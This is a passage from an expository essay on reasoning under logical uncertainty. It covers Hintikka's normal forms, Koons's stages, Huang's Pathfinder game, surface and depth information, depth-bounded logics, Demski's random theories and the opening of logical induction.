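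Looking only one level ahead can make the reasoner stop too early. Suppose exposing an inconsistency is worth $100, and the chance of exposing one is 0.1% at the next level and 15% at the level after that. Expanding only the next level is then worth 10 cents, but expanding both is worth $15.10.

This calculation also takes computing time, and so does deciding how carefully to do it. To avoid an infinite regress, the reasoner has to follow some rule without re-examining it each time, such as a fixed time limit or schedule.

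### Koons's stages

The philosopher Robert Koons described a schedule in *Applying probability to mathematical sentences* (1992). It combines Hintikka's normal forms with a gradual intake of mathematical axioms. At stage n, the reasoner does the following:

1. List every sentence whose depth is at most n and whose length is at most f(n), where f is a fixed increasing function.
2. Check each of these sentences for self-evidence.
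3. Convert the self-evident ones into normal form at depth n.
4. Keep the constituents of depth n that pass the mechanical test and appear in all of these normal forms. Koons calls them *n-possible*.

The reasoner could then use any of the weighting rules discussed earlier to divide credence among the n-possible constituents. The limit on length is necessary because there are infinitely many sentences of any given depth. Since f keeps increasing, the reasoner considers every sentence at some stage.

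For example, suppose someone finds the axioms for the order of the rational numbers self-evident, in a language with equality, and f is large enough that when each axiom comes in depends only on its depth. At stage 1 they accept that nothing is less than itself. At stage 2 they add that there is no greatest or least individual, and that of any two different individuals exactly one is less than the other. Only one nonempty possibility remains at depth 2, in which everything has something above it and something below it. The rationals fit this description, but so do the integers and three things in a circle with a < b, b < c and c < a. Transitivity and density both have depth 3, so they come in at stage 3, where transitivity rules out the circle and density rules out the integers.

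The schedule can also handle infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express, and these axioms can be arbitrarily deep. No single sentence T of the kind used earlier can include them all, but the schedule can add each one at its own stage.

Koons assumes that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a sentence is self-evident. If so, and if the self-evident sentences are consistent and include enough arithmetic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some sentence can be neither proved nor refuted from them. However many stages the reasoner completes, some n-possible constituents make that sentence true and others make it false.

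The self-evident sentences must also be consistent with one another, which is not guaranteed. Gottlob Frege accepted a principle about sets that implies that there is a set of exactly those sets that are not members of themselves:

∃y ∀x (x ∈ y ↔ ¬(x ∈ x)).

Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction that follows when x is y. The sentence has depth 2, and every constituent in its normal form violates the reappearance condition. A reasoner who found it self-evident would have no 2-possible constituents left. It would have to give up something that seemed self-evident, but the empty list would not show what.

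*Applying probability to mathematical sentences* describes the n-possible constituents as those that no effective procedure can show to be impossible, given the state of intuitive mathematics at stage n. This description is too strong if expansion counts as an effective procedure. C is 2-possible for anyone who has not yet found a self-evident sentence that excludes it, but expanding C by one level shows that it is impossible. Calling a constituent n-possible means only that the work of stage n has not excluded it.

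### What survival shows

A constituent that has survived many levels of expansion may seem more likely to be consistent than one that the reasoner has only just written down. Bayes' theorem shows when this is right. Let p be the reasoner's initial credence that the constituent is consistent, and let s(n) be the chance that it would survive n levels if it were inconsistent. A consistent constituent is certain to survive, so after n levels the credence that it is consistent is

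p / (p + (1 − p) × s(n)).

Survival can therefore never lower the credence in consistency. By completeness, every inconsistency appears eventually, so as n grows, s(n) should fall towards 0 and the credence rise towards 1. How fast the credence rises depends on s, the reasoner's prior over when inconsistencies appear. The table starts from p = 1/2.

| Chance that an inconsistency survives n levels | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
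|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^n | 0.999 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 1/log₂(n + 2) | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.909 |

If the reasoner were sure that any inconsistency would take more than 1,000 levels to appear, every entry would be 0.5. Similarly, if a program runs for an hour without halting, someone who knows nothing about it may take that as a sign that it never will. But that hour is no evidence either way to someone who has read the code and seen that the program either loops forever or counts to a huge number before halting.

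The initial credence p is also hard to choose. Lampert reports Nelte's result that "nearly all" constituents are inconsistent once the language has relations and quantifiers with overlapping scopes. Most of these constituents fail the mechanical test immediately, so the result is only weak evidence about those that pass, and only a weak reason to start with a very low p.

The sentence "there are things, and none is less than itself" has 2^256 − 1 refinements at depth 2, of which only 231 are consistent, so the chance that a random one is consistent is about 2^−248. Among the 255 that pass the test, the chance rises to 231/255, or about 0.91, and all of those that also survive to depth 3 are consistent. A reasoner at depth 2 cannot distinguish the 24 inconsistent refinements that pass from the 231 consistent ones. Survival is overwhelming evidence of consistency here, but we know this only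 because we can classify all 255 by a separate argument.

For the same reason, a record of how many constituents have failed at each level cannot show how many of the survivors will fail later. If failures have become rare, the reasoner may have found nearly all the inconsistencies, or the rest may lie much deeper.

No computable choice of s avoids serious mistakes. Suppose an algorithm calculates each constituent's survival chances, and these always fall towards 0 as depth increases. The reasoner could then calculate, for each constituent, a depth by which the chance is below 1/1,000. But no computable function bounds the depth at which inconsistencies appear, so infinitely many inconsistent constituents survive to the calculated depth. A reasoner that started at p = 1/2 is by then more than 99.9% confident that each of them is consistent. These mistakes could still be rare, because a reasoner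 can be wrong infinitely often and yet be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand.

The weights on a Hintikka tree do not reflect this evidence. A weight is a credence that a constituent is true, and a consistent constituent may well be false. Suppose the reasoner knows a model of one constituent, while a second has only survived expansion so far. Each further level the second survives makes it more likely to be consistent, so some credence should move towards it. Local redistribution moves credence only when a constituent fails. To use this evidence, a reasoner must keep a separate credence in each constituent's consistency.

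### Grouping possibilities together

A single two-place relation already gives 2^512 constituents at depth 2, so no reasoner can follow these procedures as described. Huang suggests saving space by abstraction. The reasoner chooses which kinds of individual to observe, then merges all constituents that agree about those kinds into one disjunction, which Huang calls a *super constituent*. A reasoner that observes only ten of the 512 kinds has 2^10 = 1,024 super constituents to deal with.

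Super constituents are still mutually exclusive, the reasoner can expand them, and the completeness theorem applies to them. But some sentences are not equivalent to any disjunction of super constituents, and some theorems become unprovable.

The 255 refinements considered above illustrate this. Four of their eight kinds of individual have something below them. If the reasoner ignores these four, the 255 constituents fall into only 16 groups. C lists a single kind, with something above and nothing below, so it shares a group with the 15 constituents that list this kind along with one or more of the ignored kinds. All 15 are consistent, so the reasoner can never refute the group, however deeply it expands, and cannot eliminate C. Each of the 16 groups contains a consistent constituent, so the reasoner cannot eliminate any of the 24 inconsistent ones. While it keeps this grouping, it cannot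 prove that if something has something above it, then something has something below it.

Huang calls a grouping complete if each consistent constituent has its own group. Putting every constituent in a separate group is complete and easy to compute, so Huang's statement that a complete grouping is not computable needs qualifying. No algorithm can find the smallest complete grouping at every depth, with exactly one group for each consistent constituent, because counting its groups would give the number of consistent constituents, which is not computable.

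Definitions are a form of abstraction that loses no theorems. Hintikka and Raimo Tuomela showed in 1970, as Huang recounts, that adding explicitly defined terms to a theory can expose inconsistencies at a shallower depth. For example, let By mean that something is less than y, and write the definition in two parts:

∀x ∀y (x < y → By) and ∀y (By → ∃x (x < y)).

According to C, no individual has anything less than it, so by the second part no individual is B. But each individual x has some y greater than it, and by the first part that y is B. The description of y now includes this fact at depth 2 and matches none of the kinds that C lists, so C violates the agreement condition one level earlier than before.

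The extra predicate raises the number of kinds at depth 2 from 512 to 262,144. Handling them takes much more computation, but far less than going to depth 3. The reasoner still has to find a useful definition, and a badly chosen one adds computation without exposing any inconsistency.

### A game for learning which possibilities are consistent

Someone who cannot expand every constituent might still learn to recognise the suspicious ones. Huang proposes a two-player game for this, called Pathfinder. It starts at the root of the refinement tree, and the players take turns. A player who faces a constituent has two options:

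- *Select* one of its refinements, which the other player must then face.
- *Challenge* the constituent as inconsistent, which ends the game. The challenger wins if the constituent is inconsistent and loses if it is consistent.

A player should therefore avoid handing over a constituent like C, because a good opponent will challenge it. The game never ends between perfect players, since a consistent constituent always has a consistent refinement to select. Huang suggests limiting the number of moves and calling an unfinished game a draw.

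A program could learn by playing against itself, as programs have done for chess and Go, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The aim is to learn weights close to those of a logically omniscient reasoner. A sentence counts as proved when its credence reaches 1, so training must never set a constituent's weight to 0 unless the program has refuted it. An advantage of the game is that players also learn from statements that are neither provable nor refutable, since they must recognise consistent constituents as well as inconsistent ones.

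The game needs a referee who can tell whether a challenged constituent is consistent, but no algorithm can do this in every case. Huang's referee instead expands the constituent by a fixed number of levels and applies the mechanical test. A player who correctly challenges C loses if the referee doesn't expand it, but wins if the referee expands it by one level. Whatever the fixed number of levels, the referee will misjudge some inconsistent constituents, and players trained this way learn to predict the result of a limited search. They can also gain by selecting an inconsistent constituent that the referee will not catch.

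The strategy Huang suggests for a player also has a flaw. If some refinement of a constituent has positive weight, the player challenges the constituent with probability 1 minus the constituent's own weight. This treats a low credence that a constituent is true as if it were a high credence that it is inconsistent. If All P has weight 1/4, for example, a player who faces it would challenge it with probability 3/4 and lose every challenge, because All P is consistent. This is a counterexample to Huang's claim that the strategy is optimal for a logically omniscient player. Such a player should challenge only constituents with weight 0, and a less knowledgeable player needs a separate estimate of the chance of inconsistency.

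Huang presents the game as a thought experiment and leaves implementing and testing it to later work. He also describes a variant called Trailblazer, which saves space by grouping constituents into super constituents. It gives players a third option, which is to break the current group into smaller ones and continue with one of these. A player who suspects a hidden contradiction in the group containing C could separate C from the 15 consistent constituents and pass it to the opponent, who could then challenge it.

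### Proofs, models and shorter normal forms

In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, Huang pictures each constituent of a given depth as an axis in a space. A sentence is a vector with a component along the axis of each constituent in its normal form, and two sentences that share no constituents are at right angles. The space has as many dimensions as there are constituents, so the picture doesn't save any work by itself, but it does suggest how to divide the work between looking for proofs and models.

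A single proof can eliminate many constituents at once. A few lines of ordinary logic prove that something has something above it if and only if something has something below it, and this refutes all 24 of the hidden inconsistencies. A model shows only that one constituent of each depth is consistent, because exactly one is true in it. Showing that the other 231 are consistent would take 231 more models, or a general construction like the one given earlier. Huang concludes that the same effort should usually achieve more when put into proofs than into checking models. But a search for a proof may never end, whereas one model permanently settles that a constituent is consistent.

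Huang also proposes a kind of proof that can be partly correct. An ordinary proof fails if any step is invalid. A *component proof* deals with each constituent separately, so a mistake about one doesn't affect the others. Take the claim that if something has something above it, then something has something below it. Twelve of the 255 constituents count against it. If all 255 have equal weight, the credence in the claim, given their parent, is 243/255, or about 0.953. After the reasoner refutes 11 of the 12, it is 243/244, or about 0.996. This partial proof is useful to someone who has to bet, but the claim is proved only when the reasoner refutes the twelfth constituent too.

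Lampert takes a different approach and changes the normal form itself. His algorithm moves each quantifier as far inwards as it will go, so that it governs only the parts of the sentence that mention its variable, and then writes the result as a disjunction. For example,

∃x ∃y (Px ∧ (Qy ∨ Rxy))

becomes

(∃x Px ∧ ∃y Qy) ∨ ∃x (Px ∧ ∃y Rxy).

Further steps remove redundant parts. A short sentence can stay short in Lampert's form. For example, ∃x ∃y Fxy ("something bears F to something") is already in that form, while its distributive normal form contains all but 2^32 of the 2^512 constituents of depth 2.

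Lampert argues that Hintikka's forms are so large because the possibilities they list must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, which Hintikka needed for a theory of probability. He doubts that this purpose justifies their size. In propositional logic, one can give each basic sentence a probability of one half and multiply the probabilities. This does not work for relations, because the conjuncts of a constituent are not independent of one another. Inconsistent constituents should also contribute nothing to a probability.

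These objections apply to someone who wants coherent probabilities. A Hintikka tree gives weights to whole constituents, so it does not need independent conjuncts, and by design it allows weight on inconsistencies that the reasoner has not found. But Lampert is right that anyone who only wants to see the conditions under which a sentence is true has no reason to do the extra work of making the possibilities exclusive.

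His forms cannot simply replace Hintikka's as a basis for credences, because their disjuncts can be true together. In the example, both disjuncts are true if one thing is P and bears R to something while another thing is Q. If the disjuncts have credences of 0.5 and 0.4, the credence in the whole sentence could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how much they overlap. A reasoner could split the overlapping disjuncts into exclusive ones for the few sentences it cares about. But a list of exclusive possibilities that covers every sentence of a given depth needs at least one entry for each consistent constituent of that depth.

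## Whether quantifier depth measures the effort of reasoning

Koons's stages and Huang's expansions both measure reasoning in levels of quantifier depth. Hintikka also used these levels to measure how much a person learns from a deduction, which is nothing according to the standard theory of semantic information.

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed that theory in the early 1950s. It equates the information in a sentence with the possibilities that the sentence excludes, so improbable sentences carry more. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give its two measures, where p(s) is the probability of s:

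- CONT(s) = 1 − p(s)
- INF(s) = log₂(1/p(s)), in bits

A logical truth has probability 1 and scores 0 on both measures. A conclusion is at least as probable as the premises that imply it, taken together, so it never carries more information than they do. The philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka added an equally disquieting "scandal of deduction". If deduction never gives us new information, it is hard to see the point of logic and mathematics.

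Carl Hempel answered that a theorem can be psychologically new but contains nothing objectively new. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Truth tables are such a notation for propositional logic. Distributive normal forms would be one for first-order logic if we could delete all the inconsistent constituents, but no algorithm can do that. Hintikka thought it "well-nigh absurd" to measure information by a quantity that nobody can calculate in general.

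### Surface information and depth information

He therefore distinguished two kinds of information. *Surface information* treats every constituent that the reasoner has not yet refuted as a possibility. *Depth information* counts only the consistent ones. In terms of credences on a Hintikka tree:

- surface information of s = 1 − cr(s), with the credences at the reasoner's present depth
- depth information of s = 1 − cr∞(s), with the limits of those credences once every inconsistency has come to light

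In the invented tree from earlier, A1, A2, B1 and B2 have weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and A2 is a hidden inconsistency. Local redistribution raises A1's weight to 0.6 in the limit.

| Sentence | Surface information at depth 2 | Depth information |
|---|---|---|
| X: A1 or A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y: A1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A1 or B1 or B2 (valid) | 0.2 | 0 |
| A2 (inconsistent) | 0.8 | 1 |

X and Y are equivalent, so they have the same depth information. But when a reasoner who accepts X deduces Y, their surface information rises from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0.74 to 1.32 bits. The gain of 0.2 is the weight of A2, which the deduction has excluded.

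In the example of the 255 constituents for <, a reasoner can deduce "something has something below it" from "something has something above it" and the parent of both sentences. When the reasoner does so, the credence in what it has accepted falls from 240/1020 to 228/1020, which is an information gain of log₂(240/228), or about 0.07 bits.

These gains depend on the weights from before the deduction. Once the reasoner has refuted A2 and moved A2's weight to A1, X and Y both have surface information 0.4, and deducing Y again gains nothing. The surface information of a single sentence can therefore approach its depth information from above or below, as the last two rows of the table show. If we instead keep the original weights and add up those the reasoner has excluded, the total never falls. Accepting X excludes B1 and B2, which have a combined weight of 0.4. Refuting A2 raises the total to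 0.6, where it stays because A1 is consistent.

### Propositional reasoning counts for nothing

Every truth-table tautology has credence 1 at every depth, so its surface information is always 0, and propositional deductions never gain surface information. The same holds for monadic logic once the reasoner has discarded the constituents that fail the mechanical test. Hintikka accepted this result in the propositional case. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, quotes him as saying that the term "tautology" fits the truths and inferences of propositional logic "very aptly".

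D'Agostino and Floridi object that propositional reasoning can be too hard to carry out. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that an efficient way of recognising tautologies would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. A truth table for 300 basic sentences has about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hintikka argued that it is absurd to measure information by something we can't calculate in principle. D'Agostino and Floridi reply that, by the same reasoning, it is nearly as absurd to measure it by something we can't calculate in practice.

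The two cases differ slightly, because the undecidability of first-order logic is a theorem, whereas the intractability of propositional logic is a conjecture about the hardest instances. D'Agostino and Floridi also grant that propositional truths are trivial in one objective sense, since a decision procedure exists. But someone who has to bet on a tautology with 300 basic sentences needs a price now. The Hintikka tree sets that price at 1 but provides no feasible way to find this out, so the depth-bounded reasoner is still logically omniscient about all of propositional logic.

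### New individuals

Hintikka also described the difficulty of a deduction in terms of individuals. He borrowed the word *synthetic* from Immanuel Kant for an argument that has to introduce individuals beyond those already under discussion. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2021), in *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic*, illustrate this with points joined by arrows:

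1. If a red arrow goes from x to y, there is a point z with a green arrow from x to z and another from z to y.
2. If a green arrow goes from x to y, there is a point z with a blue arrow from x to z and another from z to y.
3. If a blue arrow goes from x to y and x is coloured in, then so is y.

It follows that if a red arrow goes from a to b and a is coloured in, then so is b. The first premise gives a point c between a and b. The second gives a point d between a and c, and a point e between c and b. The colour then passes along four blue arrows from a to d, c, e and finally b. The points d and e appear in neither the premises nor the conclusion, which makes the argument synthetic in Hintikka's sense.

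However, we can reason about three of the five points at a time. We first prove that green arrows pass on colour, then use this result to prove the same for red arrows. With ten rounds of splitting, the full diagram would have 1,025 points, but ten short lemmas with three points each would still be enough. The premises have depth 3, and no lemma needs a greater depth. We therefore can't infer the length of the proof from either the number of points in the diagram or the quantifier depth.

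### The remote digit of pi

A calculation can be much longer than this and still concern a shallow sentence. Suppose a program finds the 10^100th digit of pi using m bits of memory, including the bits that record which instruction comes next. For each bit, take a monadic predicate that is true of the moments at which that bit is 1. Let K be the conjunction of three statements:

- At some moment, the memory is in its starting state.
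- For every moment there is a moment at which the memory is in the state that the program produces next. (Once the program stops, its state stays the same.)
- At no moment has the program stopped with the answer "odd".

If the digit is odd, the first two statements imply, one step at a time, the existence of a moment that the third excludes, so K is inconsistent. If the digit is even, the states of the actual run form a model of K, so K is consistent.

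K has depth 2, because "there is a moment" lies inside "for every moment". It has depth 1 if we count nested quantifiers only when they are connected, since none of its atomic formulas contains two variables. K also need not be very long. Some methods calculate a distant digit of pi using little memory but extra time, so m might be a few thousand. But with any known method, the run would take more than 10^100 steps.

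K is a monadic sentence, so the mechanical test finds all the inconsistent constituents in its normal form without further expansion. A reasoner at depth 2 that gives those constituents weight 0 therefore has credence 0 in K if the digit is odd and can have a positive credence if it is even. This reasoner in effect knows whether the digit is odd, yet it could have a credence of one half in "the digit is odd", conditional on the arithmetical axioms T, when we state the question in the language of arithmetic, so its ignorance depends on how we word the question.

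Reasoning still takes effort because, with 3,000 monadic predicates, there are 2^3000 kinds of individual, and the reasoner has to consider every set of them. Quantifier depth doesn't reflect this because it measures how many individuals a description introduces one after another, not how many descriptions there are. It identifies the part of logic where inconsistencies can stay hidden from the test, but it doesn't measure how much work the test takes.

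### Suppositions as a measure of depth

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea of levels but define them by how a reasoner uses suppositions. They call a supposition *virtual information* because it goes beyond the information the reasoner holds and serves only to reach a conclusion.

They start from a new account of "and", "or" and "not". In a truth table, every sentence is either true or false, but a reasoner may have the information that a sentence is true, that it is false, or neither. Someone can know that P ∨ Q is true without knowing which of P and Q is true. At level 0, a reasoner may use only rules that derive new information from information it already holds. For example, if it holds P ∨ Q and ¬P, it may add Q.

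D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil contrast two inferences. The first goes from P ∨ Q, Q → R and ¬P to R:

1. From P ∨ Q and ¬P, infer Q.
2. From Q → R and Q, infer R.

Each step uses only information that the reasoner already has, so the inference belongs to level 0. The second goes from P ∨ Q and P → Q to Q. No level-0 rule gets us any closer to Q, because the reasoner doesn't know whether P is true. It has to consider both cases:

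1. Suppose P. Then P → Q gives Q.
2. Suppose ¬P. Then P ∨ Q gives Q.
3. Q follows either way.

This is a level-1 inference. In general, a conclusion belongs to level k if the reasoner can reach it using any number of suppositions, nested at most k deep.

Level 0 has no tautologies. To derive "P or not P" without premises, the reasoner must suppose first P and then ¬P, so the sentence is at level 1. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay describe the levels in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* as limits on the nested use of bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. As the limit rises, the levels converge to classical propositional logic.

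Each level is tractable. D'Agostino and Floridi prove that a program can decide whether a conclusion follows at level 0 in time that grows as n², where n is the length of the input. For level k they state a bound that grows as n^(2k+2), but leave its proof to a later paper. The last column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Level | Growth of the bound | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n² | 10^4 |
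| 1 | n⁴ | 10^8 |
| 2 | n⁶ | 10^12 |
| 3 | n⁸ | 10^16 |

With no limit on the level, the bound is exponential. But a level equal to the number of basic sentences is always enough (level 20 for 20 sentences, for example), because supposing each sentence true or false in turn covers every row of the truth table. For constituents, there is no such computable bound on the depth needed to expose their inconsistencies.

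D'Agostino suggests that the level of an inference measures the mental effort it takes. A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque gives this some support. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, cite a report that over 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that it cannot be determined. They suggest that people fail to suppose anything about Anne because the puzzle does not mention whether she is married. This is plausible, but the inference from P ∨ Q and P → Q to Q is at level 1, like the puzzle, and looks much easier, so the level can be only part of the explanation.

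Long calculations are a problem for this measure too. We can describe a program's run in propositional logic by using a separate basic sentence for each bit of memory at each step. The starting values then determine all later values one at a time, without any suppositions, so even a run of a billion steps belongs to level 0. Unlike with quantifier depth, though, this description is at least as long as the run, and the bounds above depend on length, so level and length together reflect the work.

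### Belief functions on the levels

Baldi and Hosni, extending earlier work with D'Agostino, use these levels to assign degrees of belief. The agent starts with sentences whose weights come directly from its information and add up to 1. It then builds a tree of cases under each sentence. To expand a case α, it chooses a sentence β and divides the weight of α between "α and β" and "α and not β". As in a Hintikka tree, the weight of each expanded case is the sum of its children's weights.

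At level k, after up to k rounds of expansion, the agent assigns two numbers to a sentence φ:

- The *belief* B_k(φ) is the total weight of the cases from which φ follows by level-0 reasoning.
- The *plausibility* Pl_k(φ) is the total weight of the cases from which not-φ does not follow by level-0 reasoning.

(Cases that level-0 reasoning shows to be contradictory have weight 0.)

Baldi and Hosni apply this to a problem that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The agent therefore starts with weight 1/3 on "red" and 2/3 on "yellow or green", each together with the background fact that every ball has exactly one colour. At level 1, the agent splits "yellow or green" into "yellow" and "not yellow". Dividing the 2/3 equally between them is natural by symmetry, but the theory also allows other divisions.

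| Colour of the ball drawn | Belief, level 0 | Plausibility, level 0 | Both, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At level 0, the beliefs in yellow and green add up to 0, although the belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3. Ordinary probability doesn't allow this, but Baldi and Hosni regard it as an advantage because it distinguishes the known proportion of red balls from the unknown proportions of the other two. With a probability function, like a credence on a Hintikka tree, having little confidence in a sentence means having high confidence in its negation.

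The level-0 rules give red a plausibility of 1. To see that "yellow or green" excludes red, the agent has to suppose first that the ball is yellow and then that it is not. Until it does, it cannot rule out red even in the case with weight 2/3.

Baldi and Hosni prove that every classical probability function on a propositional language is the limit of a sequence of these belief functions. If the language has n basic sentences, the belief functions match the probability function exactly from level n, where every case can be a full row of the truth table. Conversely, the beliefs in any sequence of expansions converge to a probability function if every sentence is eventually decided in every case and no case contains what they call a *deep contradiction*.

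A deep contradiction is one that level-0 reasoning cannot find, such as the conjunction of P ∨ Q, P ∨ ¬Q, ¬P ∨ Q and ¬P ∨ ¬Q. No level-0 rule applies to any two of these disjunctions, but supposing P gives both Q and ¬Q, and so does supposing ¬P. This conjunction is the propositional counterpart of the constituent C, which passed the test at one depth and failed at the next. Baldi and Hosni note that an agent who gave weight to such a case would have to redistribute that weight after finding the contradiction. They exclude these cases by assumption, because allowing them would complicate the definitions without major conceptual gain for their main results.

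That is reasonable for a theory of approximating probability, but it leaves out the problem that local redistribution and global conditioning were meant to solve. The assumption is also hard to check, because to be sure that a complicated case contains no deep contradiction, the agent has to find out whether the case is classically satisfiable, which is the kind of problem the levels were supposed to avoid.

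For the tractability results, the agent receives a list of linear constraints on its beliefs, such as "the belief in φ is at most twice the belief in ψ". Deciding whether some classical probability function satisfies such constraints is NP-complete. Baldi and Hosni look instead for belief and plausibility functions that satisfy a looser version of the constraints. They prove that this takes polynomial time if the agent fixes the level k, uses the same case distinctions in every tree, and draws them only from the sentences in the constraints and their parts. Under the same restrictions, the agent can also compute in polynomial time the narrowest interval that contains the belief and plausibility of a further sentence.

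Polynomial time can still be impractical here. The algorithm in the proof tries every choice of case distinctions, and with s sentences to choose from, there can be up to s^(2^k − 1) choices at level k. For s = 50, that is 50 at level 1, 125,000 at level 2 and about 8 × 10^11 at level 3. Baldi and Hosni describe their algorithms as essentially brute force and leave better ones to future work.

Belief and plausibility also do not always determine a price for a bet. An agent that starts with no information has belief 0 and plausibility 1 in "P or not P" until it considers the two cases. These values represent its ignorance accurately, but they are compatible with any price between 0 and 1.

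### Levels for first-order logic

D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil began to extend the levels to quantifiers in their 2021 paper. They aim to combine Hintikka's new individuals with suppositions. In ordinary natural deduction, a reasoner who knows only that something is P may call it a and suppose that a is P, even if the premises never introduced that individual. In the new system, only one rule makes and later withdraws suppositions. It divides the reasoning into a case where some sentence is true and a case where it is false. The depth of an inference is how deeply that rule is nested. Whether a conclusion follows at a fixed level is decidable, although they state their main technical results without proofs.

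D'Agostino and Larese, in *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, claim that their approach measures how many individuals a formula requires us to consider together better than Hintikka's does, and that it clearly separates rules that introduce new individuals from rules that do not. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) again outlines an account of what it is to have the information that a quantified sentence is true, with a corresponding hierarchy of levels and rules of deduction.

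The propositional theory has been developed further. *Depth-bounded Reasoning* (D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) is a book about this theory and the effort of reasoning for agents with limited resources. *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites* extends the approach to first-degree entailment, a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and to related logics.

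The 2021 paper claims that each first-order level is decidable, but it claims tractability only for the propositional levels. A reasoner could therefore have a procedure for level 1 that is certain to halt and still be unable to run it to the end.

The other drawback is that, if the levels together cover all valid inferences, no algorithm can calculate which level is enough for a given sentence. Such an algorithm would decide validity, as would one that calculated the required depth of expansion.

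This matters for building belief functions on the first-order levels. An agent with enough time can check each case in propositional logic for deep contradictions before giving it any weight, but no algorithm can do this for every case in first-order logic. There, the agent would need a rule for moving weight away from cases it later finds contradictory.

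## Assigning credences without levels of depth

A reasoner can also assign credences to sentences directly, without sorting its reasoning into levels.

### Random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), defines the credence in a sentence as the chance that a randomly generated theory contains it. The theory grows one sentence at a time, as in Eisenstat's later construction, but each new sentence must pass a full test of consistency instead of a propositional one:

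1. Generate a random sentence from a grammar that chooses each symbol with a fixed probability. Short sentences come up more often than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

At least one of A and ¬A is always consistent with the sentences kept so far. The process eventually keeps one of them, which permanently rules out the other. A theorem can never cause a contradiction, so it enters the theory with probability 1. Demski proves that these credences obey the standard laws of probability. Every consistent sentence also has a positive credence, because it may be the first one considered.

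No algorithm can compute credences like these, because step 2 requires checking whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, and no algorithm can do that in every case. Demski approximates the credence in A with repeated trial runs. After adding each sentence, a run searches for contradictions for a limited time t and removes the sentence if it finds any. The run stops when it has kept A or ¬A, and the next run uses a larger t.

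As t grows, the fraction of runs that end with A converges to the ideal credence. An ideal run almost always settles A after a moderate number of draws, and once t is large enough to find every contradiction among the sentences likely to come up by then, nearly all runs go as they would with a perfect test. (Convergence is still unproved for the coin tosses of Fallenstein and Kosoy.) A run that has kept contradictory sentences because the test missed the contradiction may go on to reject both A and ¬A and never end, so a working version would have to abandon runs that take too long.

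For example, suppose the grammar produces only X, ¬X and Y, each with probability 1/3, and Y implies X by a long proof. While t is too short to find the proof, X and ¬X are equally likely to be kept, so the credence in X is 1/2. Once t is long enough, a run that has kept Y rejects ¬X. A run then keeps X whenever its first sentence is X or Y, so the credence in X is 2/3.

### Coherence over a limited set of sentences

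Gaifman's 2004 proposal, which Demski summarises, instead assigns credences only to a finite set of sentences. These credences must respect a deduction only if every sentence in the deduction belongs to the set.

Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1903 the number turned out to equal 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's belief contradicted his other beliefs about multiplication, so his credences were incoherent by the ordinary axioms. They could still satisfy Gaifman's condition as long as Mersenne's set of sentences left out the lines of that multiplication. If he had added those lines and been certain of the arithmetic in them, his credence that the number is prime would have had to fall to 0.

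Assigning credences only to a limited set of sentences fits people better than quantifier depth does. The set can match what someone has thought about, while a reasoner at depth d has a credence in every sentence of depth d or less and recognises every tautology among them. A reasoner with a limited set may fail to recognise a tautology if every derivation of it passes through sentences outside the set.

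But the condition only rules out credences. Until the factorisation enters the set, Mersenne can have any credence that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A reasoner still needs some way to choose sensible credences before it has a proof, an objection Garrabrant and colleagues made to a similar repair.

### Answering before the calculation is finished

One sensible way to assign a credence to a sentence is to look at how often similar sentences are true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. By Benford's law, about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1 (the exact proportion is log₁₀ 2), so 0.301 is a reasonable credence that this one does.

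A guarantee of convergence is not enough to produce this number. The first digit either is or is not a 1, so the credence should eventually converge to 1 or 0, but a reasoner could give any answer before then. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore looked at a sequence of increasingly hard questions and required the credence for the n-th question to approach the frequency of true answers as n grows. Their program searches for a simple class of sentences that contains the one in question, checks that no easily recognised subclass has a different frequency, and uses the frequency among the members it has already settled. It is not designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit. Logical induction, which appeared in the same year, has guarantees both for matching frequencies and for obeying those laws in the limit.

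### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction* describes a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Three things determine what happens:

- **Prices.** On each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The prices are its credences.
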